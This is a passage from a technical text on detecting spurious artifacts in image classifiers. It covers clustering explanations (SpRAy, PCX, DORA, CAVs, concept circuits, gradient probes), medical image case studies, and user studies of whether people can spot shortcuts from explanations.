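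SpRAy separated four strategies that the Fisher vector classifier used on the horse photographs: detecting a horse and rider, detecting wooden hurdles and other riding equipment, detecting the watermark in portrait pictures, and detecting the watermark in landscape pictures. The watermark probably formed two clusters because its position in the shrunken heatmap depends on the picture's shape.

Lapuschkin and colleagues also used SpRAy to find an artifact they had missed when they examined the heatmaps of all 20 classes by hand. The deep network accepts only square images, so the software pads other images at the edges. In aeroplane pictures, the padding is mostly plain blue, and the network had learned to use it as a sign of an aeroplane. Changing the padding method strongly affected the network's output. Inspecting the original photographs would not have revealed this artifact, because the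 software added the padding later.

### Inner layers and ImageNet

ImageNet's classification benchmark has 1,000 classes, too many to examine the eigenvalues of each by hand. Anders and colleagues extended SpRAy to rank the classes automatically and to cluster relevance from the network's intermediate layers as well as pixel heatmaps.

They first showed why it isn't enough to look for unusual activations. They added a small grey square to 25% of the aeroplane pictures in CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. In another version, they added the square to 10% of all pictures and changed those labels to "airplane", which makes it a backdoor. They then ranked the pictures labelled "airplane" by how far their activations extended in the direction of greatest variation. For the backdoor, the ranking separated affected from unaffected pictures perfectly. For the artifact, it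 did barely better than chance. (The network may not have learned to use the square, however.)

To rank classes, Anders and colleagues use Fisher discriminant analysis, which looks for the direction in which clusters are furthest apart relative to their own spread. If $S^{(b)}$ describes the spread between the cluster means and $S^{(w)}$ the spread within the clusters, the separability along a direction $v$ is

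$$\frac{v^\top S^{(b)} v}{v^\top S^{(w)} v}.$$

The number of clusters is unknown, so they repeat the calculation for several clusterings $C$ and average the resulting scores $R(C)$:

$$\tau = \frac{1}{|\mathbb{K}|} \sum_{C \in \mathbb{K}} R(C),$$

where $\mathbb{K}$ is the set of clusterings. A class with a high $\tau$ contains clearly distinct decision strategies, so an investigator should look at it first.

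They tested the score on handwritten digits. For each of the ten digits, they coloured 20% of its training images and trained a separate network. Six of the networks had clearly separable heatmaps. Five of these six had below 30% accuracy on test images that were all in the artifact colour, compared with 98–99% on ordinary ones, so they had evidently learned the colour. The colour affected the sixth, for the digit 1, much less, despite its high separability. Conversely, the network for the digit 8 often misclassified coloured digits as 8s, although its $\tau$ was close to zero.

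On ImageNet, Anders and colleagues inspected the 20 classes with the highest $\tau$, the 20 with the lowest and 63 chosen at random. Among the top 20, $\tau$ was a good guide to which classes contained a likely artifact. In the other two groups it was little better than guessing, and even some of the lowest-scoring classes contained a likely artifact. The researchers judged by eye what counted as a likely artifact, so the comparison tests how well $\tau$ leads to suspicious images but doesn't show whether the network depends on them.

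The suspicious clusters included a watermark on images of garbage trucks, mannequin heads in images of stoles, and the cutting pattern on jigsaw puzzles. Images of cartons had two watermarks, one in Chinese characters across the middle and one in Latin letters at the bottom right, which also appeared in other classes.

The best layer to search depended on the class. For laptops, the clusters separated best in the pixel heatmaps, where one cluster contained the same computer-generated laptop lid with different patterns printed on it. Mountain bikes also separated best there, because of a grey border and a watermark. Swimming trunks separated best at an inner layer. To find out which clusters caused this separation, the researchers recomputed $\tau$ without each cluster in turn. The two most distinct clusters contained ordinary pictures of swimming trunks. Only the third suggested a shortcut,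 because all its pictures showed men's upper bodies, and inspecting only the most distinct cluster would have missed it.

### Clustering channels instead of images

Two pixel heatmaps are similar only if their relevance lies in similar places. If a ruler is on the left of one picture and on the right of another, their heatmaps may not overlap. Summing each channel's relevance over all positions, or taking the maximum, removes this difference. Both pictures then have high relevance in the channels that respond to rulers.

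The result is a table of numbers with one row per image and one column per channel. SpRAy compares the rows to find groups of images that the classifier handles in the same way. Comparing the columns finds groups of channels that matter in the same images. Here is a made-up example with three channels:

| Image | Channel 1 | Channel 2 | Channel 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| B | 3 | 6 | 1 |
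| C | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| D | 2 | 4 | 1 |

Channels 1 and 2 have a cosine similarity of 1 because one column is twice the other. Their similarity to channel 3 is only 0.27. If B and D are the images with rulers, channels 1 and 2 probably respond to rulers. An investigator can plot the channels on a plane with a program such as UMAP, which puts similar items close together, and look at the example images for any channels that lie apart from the rest. This method relies on the network having several channels for the same thing, since a single ruler channel would not form a group.

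DORA (Data-agnostic Representation Analysis), which Bykov and colleagues introduced in 2023, compares channels by activation instead of relevance. It generates images that activate a given channel as strongly as possible and records how strongly those images activate every other channel. Two channels are close if their lists of responses are similar. Because DORA can generate its own images, it doesn't need the training data, although it also works with real images. Like any method based on activations, it shows what the network encodes but not whether the network uses it.

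Prototypical Concept-based Explanations (PCX), which Dreyer and colleagues published in 2024, looks for typical strategies instead of unusual ones. It describes the channel relevances $r$ of a class's images as a mixture of several bell-shaped (Gaussian) distributions:

$$p(r) = \sum_k \pi_k \, \mathcal{N}(r; \mu_k, \Sigma_k).$$

The mean $\mu_k$ is a prototype that lists how relevant each channel is under strategy $k$. The weight $\pi_k$ is the share of images that follow this strategy, and $\Sigma_k$ describes how much those images vary around the prototype. An artifact present in half of a class is too common to be an outlier, but it can still have its own prototype.

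### A test on four medical data sets

In *Ensuring Medical AI Safety*, Pahde and colleagues compared these searches on three collections of medical images and one of electrocardiograms (ECGs, recordings of the heart's electrical activity). They studied artifacts already in the images and also inserted an artifact of their own into a single class of each collection.

| Data set | Size | Artifacts already present | Inserted artifact |
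| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ISIC 2019, skin lesions | 25,331 | coloured patches, rulers, skin markers, reflections | microscope circle in 20% of melanomas |
| HyperKvasir, endoscopy | 10,662 | insertion tubes | timestamp in 10% of images showing disease |
| CheXpert, chest X-rays | 28,878 | pacemakers | extra brightness in 10% of images with enlarged hearts |
| PTB-XL, ECGs | 21,837 | none studied | constant signal for one second in 50% of records with a thickened heart chamber |

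VGG16, ResNet50 and a vision transformer, trained on the images, and a one-dimensional ResNet, trained on the ECGs, all learned the inserted artifacts. When every test image contained the artifact, ResNet50's accuracy fell from 87% to 28% on ISIC, from 97% to 60% on HyperKvasir and from 81% to 42% on CheXpert. On the ECGs, accuracy fell only from 96% to 94%, but the false-positive rate for the affected condition rose from 0% to 43%.

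Pahde and colleagues searched one class at a time, because otherwise the clusters might reproduce the classes. For melanoma in ResNet50, the pixel heatmaps formed a cluster for the microscope circle, which is always in roughly the same place, but the ruler images were scattered across the plot. The relevances after the third of ResNet50's four blocks formed clusters for both the circle and rulers. Clustering the channels by relevance revealed groups for rulers and a bluish tint, while using DORA revealed rulers and white hairs.

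Other classes had different artifacts. One cluster of ordinary mole images had coloured patches, and clusters of images of benign keratosis, a harmless growth, had reflections and skin markers. The same ruler channels were relevant to both melanoma and benign keratosis. One PCX prototype for ordinary moles relied on red skin.

The three types of search sometimes disagreed. For six artifacts, the main results were:

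| Artifact and network | Clusters of images | Clusters of channels | PCX |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Microscope circle, ResNet50 | outlier | outlier | own prototype |
| Insertion tube, VGG16 | a group, but no outlier | a group, but no outlier | own prototype |
| Timestamp, ResNet50 | outlier | a group, but no outlier | own prototype |
| Pacemaker, VGG16 | outlier | outlier | no clear prototype |
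| Brightness, VGG16 | outlier | not found | own prototype |
| ECG signal, 1D ResNet | a group, but no outlier | outlier | own prototype |

An artifact can look unusual in one search and normal in another. Images with timestamps stood out from the rest, but the channels that detected the timestamps did not. The artifact in the ECG signal stood out only in the channels, probably because half of the records contained it. PCX assigned this artifact a prototype that covered 50% of the test records, exactly the share the researchers had inserted it into.

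PCX had no clear prototype for pacemakers, because a channel that responds to such objects was relevant in all of the prototypes. Even the channels that PCX linked to extra brightness had example images that didn't look noticeably bright, so someone inspecting the channels alone would probably not have recognized this artifact.

The vision transformer was harder to search by channel. Its last layer has no ReLU, so a channel may be strongly positive or negative, and the size of its activation doesn't show how much of a concept is present. Clustering the images still revealed the brightness artifact in the X-rays. On HyperKvasir, PCX found only prototypes that differed in medically valid features.

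Each studied artifact turned up in at least one search, but the task was easier than a real investigation because Pahde and colleagues knew which artifacts they had inserted, and earlier research had described many of the others. They judged by eye whether a cluster stood apart and what its images had in common. The results don't show how many artifacts an investigator without this knowledge would find, or how many harmless clusters they would have to examine first.

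### From a few examples to all the affected images

A cluster usually contains only some of the images with the artifact, but these can serve as the first examples for a CAV. Pahde and colleagues ranked test images by their bias scores and measured how well the ranking separated images with and without each artifact. CAVs generally separated them better than the best single channel, which was chosen on a separate set of images.

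They report AUC (here the chance that an affected image ranks above an unaffected one) and average precision. For each image with the artifact, average precision takes the share of images ranked at or above it that contain the artifact, then averages these shares. Average precision is more useful here because artifacts are often rare. If 10 of 1,000 images contain an artifact and 20 clean images rank above all of them, AUC is still 0.98. Average precision is only 0.21, and the investigator has to look at 20 clean images before finding the first affected one.

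The average precision of CAVs depended strongly on the layer:

| Artifact | VGG16, four layers | ResNet50, four blocks | Vision transformer, last layer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Coloured patch | 0.98–1.00 | 1.00 | 0.96 |
| Ruler | 0.85–0.93 | 0.87–0.92 | 0.88 |
| Microscope circle | 0.84–0.89 | 0.86–0.92 | 0.83 |
| Timestamp | 0.43–0.85 | 0.87–0.96 | 0.90 |
| Pacemaker | 0.16–0.87 | 0.26–0.83 | 0.47 |
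| Brightness | 0.97–1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

In VGG16, average precision for retrieving the pacemaker was 0.16 in the fourth convolutional layer and 0.87 in the tenth. For the timestamp, it was highest in the fourth layer (0.85) and lowest in the last (0.43), although AUC was 0.97 or 0.98 in both. The brightness artifact was very hard to recognize from example images but could be retrieved almost perfectly from every layer.

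Some of the apparent errors were labelling mistakes. Among the images not labelled as containing a ruler or a pacemaker, those with the highest bias scores did contain one. The retrieval figures for these two artifacts are therefore probably a little too low.

Pahde and colleagues also used CAV heatmaps to locate the timestamp and the microscope circle, for which they knew the exact pixels. They measured the share of relevance that fell inside the true area. They also turned the heatmaps into black-and-white masks and compared these with the true masks using intersection over union, which is the area that both masks cover divided by the area that either covers. Heatmaps from middle layers located the timestamp best, while those from earlier layers were best for the circle.

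For the microscope circle, the overlap was low in every layer because the heatmaps marked only its rim. If the rim makes up a tenth of the true area and the mask covers exactly the rim, all the relevance falls inside the artifact but the overlap is only 0.1. The heatmap may well be correct, since a network can recognize the circle from the edge between dark and light without using the rest of the black area. But covering the artifact with this mask would leave most of it visible.

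### Automating the inspection

All these searches end with a person inspecting images. SemanticLens (2025) automates part of this by using a model such as CLIP to compare the channels' example images with written descriptions. An investigator can search for channels related to "ruler", or check all channels against lists of expected valid and spurious concepts and examine those that match neither list. This shows what a channel appears to detect but not whether the classifier uses it. A brightness shift would probably be hard to find this way, because people couldn't recognize it from the example images either.

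#### Concept circuits

Two methods from 2026 try to identify suspicious concepts without comparing them with descriptions. Chen, Li and Peng (2026), in *"World Knowledge" in the Weights*, do this for vision transformers. Each transformer layer contains a small network, called an MLP, that processes every token separately. They train a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder, to reproduce the MLPs' outputs from a few active concepts at a time:

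$$z^l = \phi(W_{\text{enc}}^l x^l), \qquad \hat{y}^l = \sum_{l' \le l} W_{\text{dec}}^{l' \to l} z^{l'}.$$

Here $x^l$ is the input to the MLP in layer $l$, $z^l$ contains the concepts' strengths, $\phi$ keeps only a few of them active, and $\hat{y}^l$ is the reconstructed output. The learned weights connect concepts in different layers. The connection from concept $s$ to a later concept $t$ is

$$w_{s \to t} = \Big\langle \sum_l W_{\text{dec}}^{s,l}, \, W_{\text{enc}}^{t} \Big\rangle,$$

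where the sum covers the layers between them. Two concepts can have a strong connection even if they are almost never active together, so Chen and colleagues multiply $w_{s \to t}$ by the share of cases in which both are active. The result is a map of connections for the whole model, which they call a global concept circuit.

The circuits were checked by replacing the ten concepts most strongly connected to each of 50 ImageNet classes with their average values. CLIP's accuracy on these classes fell from 60% to 22%, while replacing random concepts did not reduce it. Without the adjustment for concepts that are active together, accuracy fell only to 48%. The accuracy of a transformer trained on ImageNet's labels fell from 70% to 44%, and that of DINO, which learns without labels, fell from 76% to 62%.

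Chen and colleagues call a concept spurious if it has a strong connection to the class's main concept but is rarely active together with it. In the transformer trained on ImageNet's labels, this rule flagged graffiti for freight cars and bird feeders for hummingbirds. Neuhaus and colleagues had already linked both to the same classes in their search of ImageNet. However, these are only two classes, and matching known artifacts shows little about how often the rule flags concepts that aren't spurious.

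The rule would also fail for an artifact that appears in most images of a class, because the artifact would have a high co-activation and the method would classify it as a genuine cause. Chen and colleagues try to prevent this by combining images from three data sets, which helps only if those data sets don't share the artifact.

They also tested whether their concepts could be used to correct errors on Waterbirds, a data set in which most waterbirds appear against water and most landbirds against land. They switched off the concepts that appeared in the circuits for only one type of background. CLIP's accuracy on waterbirds against land rose from 48% to 71%, while its accuracy on landbirds against land fell from 98% to 95%. Switching off the same number of randomly chosen active concepts reduced accuracy on waterbirds against land to 22%. These results support the claim that the circuits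 contain concepts the model uses, but the researchers first had to sort the training images by background, so they already knew the artifact.

#### Gradient probes

Vitry, Edgeworth and colleagues (2026), in *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail*, start from the classifier's mistakes. Their method needs images with correct class labels but no labels for artifacts. For each class, it cuts patches from the images that the classifier assigned to that class and finds concept directions by non-negative matrix factorization. It then takes a misclassified image and moves its activations $a$ a step in the direction that reduces the error $\mathcal{L}$:

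$$a' = a - d \, \nabla_a \mathcal{L}.$$

The step size is $d$, and the network's weights stay the same. If a classifier relies on water to recognize waterbirds, correcting a waterbird that it missed should add the water concept. Correcting a landbird that it mistook for a waterbird should remove it. The bias score for concept $k$ and class $y$ is the average of the two effects,

$$S_{y,k} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(E_{\text{FN}} + E_{\text{FP}}\right).$$

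$E_{\text{FN}}$ is the share of missed images in which the step switches the concept on, minus the share in which it switches it off. $E_{\text{FP}}$ is the share of false alarms in which the step switches the concept off, minus the share in which it switches it on. If the step adds water to 80% of the missed waterbirds and removes it from 70% of the false alarms, with no changes the other way, water scores 0.75.

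On Waterbirds, concepts with a score above 0.55 were mostly about the background, which made up over 80% of the pixels in their most typical patches on average. Vitry and colleagues therefore use 0.55 as the threshold for calling a concept biased. In networks trained on coloured digits without a bias, no concept scored above 0.7, so concepts scoring between 0.55 and 0.7 could still be false alarms.

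They also measured each concept's correlation with the known artifact, on a scale from 0 (no relation) to 1. On Waterbirds, the average was 0.39 for the concepts they flagged and 0.15 for the rest. On CelebA, where the classifier has to recognize blond hair and the artifact is gender, the averages were only 0.16 and 0.12. Suppressing the highest-ranked concepts still improved accuracy in the worst-performing group by up to 17.9 percentage points on Waterbirds and 10.4 on CelebA. Some of the CelebA concepts therefore affected the errors even though they were only weakly correlated with gender.

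The method works only if some images break the correlation. In Nauta and colleagues' skin images, no malignant lesion had a coloured patch next to it, so the malignant lesions that a classifier mistook for benign would contain no patch to remove. If the patch concept is active only when a patch is present, $E_{\text{FP}}$ can't be positive and the score can't exceed 0.5, which is below the threshold, however heavily the classifier relies on patches.

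### Rare but valid strategies

An unusual cluster may also come from a sensible response to unusual images. Some melanomas have little or no pigment, so a good classifier has to recognize them by other features. The explanations for these images could form a small, separate cluster, like those for images with rulers. Suppressing the strategy behind that cluster would make the classifier worse at finding these melanomas.

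The 2026 rules don't avoid this problem. Chen and colleagues treat a concept as spurious when it has a strong connection but low co-activation, which is also true of a valid sign that is strong but rare. Vitry and colleagues' score can also be high for a valid but imperfect sign. If melanomas usually have irregular borders, a classifier will tend to miss melanomas with smooth borders and mistake harmless lesions with irregular borders for melanomas. Correcting these errors adds an irregular border to the missed melanomas and removes it from the harmless lesions, as it would for an artifact.

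The bluish tint that Pahde and colleagues found for melanoma is a harder case. It is an artifact if it comes from the camera or the lighting, but dermatologists regard a blue-white veil over part of a lesion as a sign of melanoma. Someone who knows the subject has to look at where the relevant channels respond and decide whether they detect the artifact, the veil, or both.

Medical knowledge alone may not answer such questions. For example, the coloured patches beside benign lesions make sense only to someone who knows that one contributing group studied moles in children. Pahde and colleagues recommend that medical experts and the model's developers inspect the clusters together. Including someone who knows how the images were collected would also help.

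## What people can read from the explanations

Every search for artifacts ends with a person looking at explanations and deciding whether the classifier relies on something it shouldn't. Two user studies from 2022 measured how well people make this judgement. One found that CRP helped them considerably, while the other found that explanations mostly failed. The studies gave participants different tasks, so the results conflict less than they seem to.

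### A border around the picture

Achtibat and colleagues trained two VGG-16 networks on ImageNet photographs of 224 by 224 pixels. For the first network, they added a black border, 9 pixels wide, only to images from 30 randomly chosen classes. For the second, they added it to every image. The border therefore carried information about the class only in the first network's training data.

All the test images had the border. Cropping it out lowered the first network's score for the class by 31.2% on average, but the second network's by only 0.3%. Every test image was a clear case, with a drop of at least 20% for the first network or a change of less than 2% for the second.

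In September 2022, the researchers recruited 125 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site for small paid tasks, and assigned 25 to each of five explanation methods. Each participant saw 14 explanations, seven from each network, and answered a yes-or-no question about whether the border had affected the prediction. Participants also rated their confidence and the clarity of the explanation.

Four of the groups saw a single heatmap per image, made by one of these methods:

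- LRP, with a mixture of the epsilon and positive-weight rules.
- Integrated Gradients, which averages the gradient over a series of images between a blank starting image and the real one, then multiplies it by the difference between the two.
- SHAP, which hides combinations of superpixels and measures how the output changes.
- Grad-CAM, which combines a late layer's activation maps into one coarse heatmap, using gradients as weights.

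The CRP group saw the four most relevant channels in a late layer, each with a conditional heatmap, a masked copy of the image, masked example images and a short label.

When the network used the border, the CRP group recognized this in 89.1% of cases (the true positive rate). When it didn't, they correctly answered no in 72.6% (the true negative rate). The rates were 74.9% and 52.6% for Grad-CAM, and 53.7% and 49.7% for Integrated Gradients. Guessing would give 50% for both rates.

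| Method | Accuracy | Confidence | Clarity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CRP | 80.9% | 76.1% | 64.1% |
| Grad-CAM | 63.7% | 70.5% | 64.9% |
| SHAP | 58.3% | 74.2% | 67.7% |
| LRP | 56.6% | 74.3% | 71.8% |
| Integrated Gradients | 51.7% | 77.0% | 70.7% |

CRP was significantly more accurate than each of the other methods (p < 0.0008). It uses the same kind of backward pass as LRP, but splitting the relevance by channel and adding examples raised accuracy by 24 percentage points over LRP.

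The study doesn't show which of these additions helped. The labels are a particular concern because one that mentions a frame or border would give away much of the answer. A program called MILAN suggested the labels, and the researchers refined them where they thought it necessary. Testing another group with CRP but no labels would have shown how much the labels contributed.

Accuracy varied by 29 points between methods, while confidence appears to have hardly varied. Participants who saw Integrated Gradients were the least accurate and the most confident, but their lead in confidence over the CRP group is within the margin of error. CRP got the lowest rating for clarity, although Grad-CAM's was nearly as low. Achtibat and colleagues suggest that the amount of information may have overwhelmed some participants.

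Some of the other methods also have trouble with borders. A border runs through many superpixels, so SHAP can hide several of them and still leave most of the border visible. Integrated Gradients gives no relevance to pixels that match the starting image, so a black border gets none if that image is black.

Many CRP explanations are harder to read than those for a border. In Achtibat and colleagues' explanation for a koala image, four of the five most relevant channels lie on the animal's face, and it isn't obvious what any of them detects. For a grey bird, the example images helped little because the data set contained only birds, which share many features. Adding example images from ImageNet made it easier to tell what two channels of another bird classifier detect.

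### False alarms

With all five methods, participants were better at recognizing that a network used the border than at recognizing that it didn't. Even in the CRP group, 27.4% of answers about the network that didn't use the border were false alarms, compared with 47.4% in the Grad-CAM group.

These errors matter more in a real search than in the study, where half of the explanations came from a network that used the artifact. Suppose an investigator suspects 100 artifacts and the network uses only 10. With the CRP group's error rates, the investigator would correctly confirm about 9 of those 10 and wrongly confirm about 25 of the other 90.

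Some false alarms come from the heatmap itself. Achtibat and colleagues occasionally saw a disproportionate amount of relevance on the border for the network that did not use it. A border can receive relevance without affecting the score, as darkness did in the three-input network. Removing darkness left the score unchanged, but the positive-weight rule still gave it 40% of the relevance.

Even with the basic rule, CRP can also mislead because one channel's conditional heatmap may show relevance on the border that another channel cancels out. Only someone who looks at both heatmaps will notice. Achtibat and colleagues showed participants only the four most relevant channels, which may explain some of the false alarms.

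### When nobody names the artifact

*Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) studies the harder task of finding an artifact that the user has no reason to suspect. For example, an engineer might have to check a network that detects arthritis in knee X-rays, without knowing that it relies on a hospital's tag in the images.

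They trained networks on hand X-rays (to estimate the stage of bone development), knee X-rays (to grade arthritis) and photographs of ten dog breeds. In each data set, they added an artifact to the images of one class: a small text tag, a pair of vertical stripes or a blurred background. They confirmed that the resulting "spurious" networks relied on the artifact by adding it to other images and counting how often the prediction switched to that class. The predictions of "normal" networks, trained without the artifact, rarely switched.

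Three measures compare heatmaps:

- Known-signal detection takes an image with the artifact and compares the spurious network's heatmap with an ideal one that marks only the artifact. A high value is good.
- Cause for concern takes an image without the artifact and compares the heatmaps of the spurious and normal networks. A high value is bad, because nothing in the spurious network's heatmap would alert the engineer.
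- False alarm makes the same comparison on an image with the artifact. A high value is again bad, because the normal network appears to rely on the artifact too.

The similarity score is 1 for identical pictures. Adebayo and colleagues treat 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and anything above 0.75 as high. The table gives the range of scores across three methods: the plain gradient, Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients of many noisy copies of the image.

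| Artifact and images | Known-signal detection | Cause for concern | False alarm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tag, hands | 0.65–0.67 | 0.35–0.39 | 0.51–0.55 |
| Tag, knees | 0.47–0.51 | 0.32–0.35 | 0.45–0.47 |
| Tag, dogs | 0.71–0.79 | 0.39–0.42 | 0.59–0.68 |
| Blur, hands | 0.19–0.21 | 0.24–0.29 | 0.47–0.49 |
| Blur, knees | 0.13–0.18 | 0.22–0.27 | 0.33–0.38 |
| Blur, dogs | 0.29–0.31 | 0.33–0.38 | 0.47–0.56 |

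The heatmaps marked the tag fairly well but not the blur. Results for stripes were similar to those for the tag. (The blur figures are less certain than they look. For hand X-rays, another table in the appendix gives values from 0.49 to 0.92 for what seems to be the same known-signal comparison, and the paper doesn't explain the difference.)

A fourth method, Guided Backpropagation, discards negative signals at every ReLU during the backward pass. It had the best known-signal detection for the tag, at 0.76 to 0.88, but also the highest values on the other two measures. Its heatmaps look much the same for every network, as expected of a method that changes the backward pass this way.

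A variant of the false-alarm measure compares the normal network's heatmap with the ideal heatmap for the artifact. For tags on dog photographs, the plain gradient scored 0.76 for the normal network and 0.71 for the spurious one, so the network that ignored the tag looked slightly more dependent on it. For tags on knee X-rays, SmoothGrad scored 0.48 and 0.49. Part of this similarity may come from blank areas, since an ideal heatmap is empty everywhere except at the tag. Even so, an engineer can't identify the faulty network from a score that barely differs between the two.

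The cause-for-concern results are harder to interpret. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the heatmaps give no warning of an unknown artifact, but values of 0.22 to 0.42 mean that the two networks' heatmaps looked rather different. Their conclusion may still be right, because two normal networks trained from different starting weights would also produce different heatmaps, and an engineer with only one network has nothing to compare it with.

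#### Concepts and training images

Adebayo and colleagues also tested TCAV, which measures sensitivity to a concept the investigator names. It detected reliance on the tag and the stripes, but not the blur, when they tested those concepts directly. When they tested only medically meaningful concepts, such as the wrist and finger joints, the scores for spurious and normal networks did not differ significantly. TCAV was less prone to false alarms than the heatmaps.

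ACE cuts images into segments to find concepts automatically. In a brief examination, its segmentation isolated the tag in only 25% of the examples and was ineffective for stripes and blur.

The last type of explanation uses influence functions to rank the training images by how much each affects the network's error on a test image. When the test image had a tag, the top of a spurious network's list contained more tagged images than a normal network's. But to find the tag this way, an engineer has to choose a tagged test image and then notice what the listed images share. More of the spurious network's top images also belonged to the correct class, which could make the network look more trustworthy.

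#### Would you recommend this network?

To find out what people make of these explanations, Adebayo and colleagues recruited 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model before. They randomly divided them into a group that they told about possible artifacts and a group that they didn't. Participants rated how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The median ratings were:

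| Explanation | Not told, normal | Not told, spurious | Told, normal | Told, spurious |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influence functions | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only participants who saw TCAV explanations and knew about the possible artifacts rejected the network that relied on a spurious artifact. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that TCAV, the concept method, was the only effective one, and only when the artifact was visible and people knew about it beforehand.

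Among participants who knew nothing about artifacts, all three methods produced a statistically significant drop in the spurious network's median rating, from 4 to 3. The normal network's median stayed at 4 with SmoothGrad and TCAV, so these two methods seem to have made people more hesitant about the spurious network specifically. But a median of 3 is the middle of the scale and wouldn't stop the network from being used in a hospital. The ratings also don't show whether anyone had identified the artifact, since people may hesitate for other reasons.

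### How the two studies fit together

Achtibat and colleagues named the border in their question, so their participants are comparable to the group that Adebayo and colleagues told about artifacts. The two studies largely agree that single heatmaps helped such participants little and that a concept-based method helped them more.

The disagreement is about unknown artifacts, which the CRP study didn't test. Achtibat and colleagues list their participants' prior knowledge and differences in technical training as limitations. Someone who hasn't heard about the border might notice nothing wrong in the same four channels.

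Adebayo and colleagues didn't test LRP or CRP. TCAV misses unknown artifacts because somebody has to name the concept first, whereas CRP can rank every channel in a layer even if nobody knows what the channels detect. But a channel that responds only to the artifact has no relevance on an image without it and won't rank near the top, so the investigator still has to look at an affected image.

The cause-for-concern measure assumes that the investigator has only clean images, which is stricter than assuming the investigator doesn't know about the artifact. An engineer with the training data would also have the tagged X-rays, and an automated search would include them. Neither study showed participants the clusters that such a search produces, so neither measures how well people perform when they use search methods.

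It is also unknown whether CRP would help people notice a diffuse artifact such as blur. Pahde and colleagues' X-rays give some reason to doubt it, because the example images for the brightness artifact's channels didn't look noticeably bright. Doctors might be better than Mechanical Turk workers at judging whether a visible feature is valid, but neither study tested doctors as a group.

### Later user studies

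No user study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have tested whether people can use CRP, or a similar method on an ordinary trained classifier, to find an artifact they haven't been told about. Several recent studies examine related abilities.

*ConEx* (2026) asked 58 participants to match a highlighted concept with example explanations and describe it in one or two words. This measures whether people understand a concept in the same way, but not whether they realize that a classifier shouldn't use it. In *DEXTER* (2025), participants compared generated images with heatmaps and judged what the two had in common. In *Sparks of Explainability* (2025), 1,150 Mechanical Turk participants tried to predict a classifier's decisions after seeing explanations. Their predictions were worse with uninformative explanations than with none.

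Two experiments on railway safety are closer to the problem of recognizing artifacts. Both used a simulated classifier that judged whether people near railway tracks were in danger and explained each decision with a set of example images. Müller (2025), in *When concept-based XAI is imprecise*, asked 33 participants to rate the system from 0 to 100 and to label what it had seen. Sets that shared only a superficial feature, such as red clothing or sunglasses, got the lowest average rating, 31.9, compared with 62.8 for sets that closely matched the scene. But participants mentioned a superficial feature in only 41.9% of their labels for these low-rated sets, and some simply wrote "person" or "man". People may therefore sense that a concept is wrong without identifying the artifact.

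In *When more precision is worse*, Müller and Klausing (2026) included the irrelevant feature in an otherwise sensible explanation. In some sets, all five example images repeated the background of the original scene, which suggested that the system relied on it. In others, the background varied. The 59 participants gave average ratings of 55.0 and 53.6, a difference that was not statistically significant. Only five rated the system at least 5 points higher when the background varied, while 14 did so when it stayed the same.

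This happened even though an instruction video had warned participants that examples can be too similar and that such a system may fail on other images. When the examples got the person's distance from the tracks wrong, participants preferred a repeated background. Müller and Klausing suggest that people may have judged whether the features in the pictures mattered for safety, rather than what the system had learned. The participants were novices who rated the system's overall performance, so the experiment doesn't show how they would have answered a direct question about the background. It does suggest that an artifact is easier to overlook in the background of every example than as an isolated watermark.

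*Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (Enouen and Galhotra, 2025) presents a method for correcting models that first compute a list of concepts and then predict the class from that list alone. Users inspect the concepts and mark those the model shouldn't use, such as beaches in a bird classifier. The method then retrains the model to rely less on the marked concepts. This improved accuracy in the worst-performing group by up to 26% over the original model. The gain depends on both the users' choices and the retraining, so it doesn't measure how many artifacts people recognized. These models are also built around readable concepts, unlike the ordinary classifiers that CRP explains.

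## Why relevance does not show harm

Someone who reads an explanation correctly learns that a concept contributed to the score. To judge whether the concept did harm, they also need to know what the classifier would have decided without it and which decision was correct.

Suppose the three-input network classifies a lesion as melanoma if the score is above 2.5, and the dark, irregular lesion with a ruler, $x = (2, 1, 1)$, is a melanoma. Its score is 5, and the ruler has a relevance of 4 under the basic rule. Without the ruler, the ruler channel switches off and the score is 3, so the network classifies the lesion correctly with or without the ruler.

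A paler, benign lesion with a regular border has the input $x = (1, 0, 1)$. The channel activations are 1 and 1.5, so the score is $1 + 2 \times 1.5 = 4$ and the network misclassifies the lesion as a melanoma. The ruler's relevance is again 4. Without the ruler, the score is 1 and the network classifies the lesion correctly. The table also includes a very dark melanoma, for which the ruler channel is almost inactive.

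| Lesion | Score | Relevance of the ruler | Score without the ruler | Effect of removing the ruler |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Melanoma, $(3.9, 1, 1)$ | 5 | 4 | 4.9 | none, still correct |
| Melanoma, $(2, 1, 1)$ | 5 | 4 | 3 | none, still correct |
| Benign, $(1, 0, 1)$ | 4 | 4 | 1 | corrects an error |

The ruler determined the outcome in only the last of the three cases. Subtracting its relevance from the score gives 1, 1 and 0, all below the threshold, which wrongly suggests that it determined the outcome in all three.

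The positive-weight rule does better here, giving the ruler relevances of 0.1, 2 and 3, which exactly match the drops in the score. But even an exact match doesn't show that the ruler did harm. If the pale lesion were an early melanoma, the score, the relevance and the drop would all be the same, and the ruler would have led the network to the right answer. The true diagnosis isn't stored in the network, so it can't be calculated from the weights and activations.

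### A watermark and a band-aid

In a VGG16 network trained on ImageNet, Achtibat and colleagues found an artifact that seems harmless. The heatmap for a photograph of a safe highlighted a horizontal band across the middle, where there is a watermark. They computed how relevant each channel of a late layer was within that band, then set the 20 most relevant channels to zero, one after another, and recorded the network's confidence in its four leading classes. The watermark channels had helped the prediction, but the network still recognized the safe without them.

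Switching off 20 channels usually lowers confidence much more. In a separate test on 250 images that a VGG16 network had classified confidently, switching off the 20 most relevant of a late layer's 512 channels removed 95% of the confidence on average. The comparison is rough because those channels were chosen for their relevance to the whole image, not to one region, but it suggests that most of the evidence for the safe lay outside the watermark.

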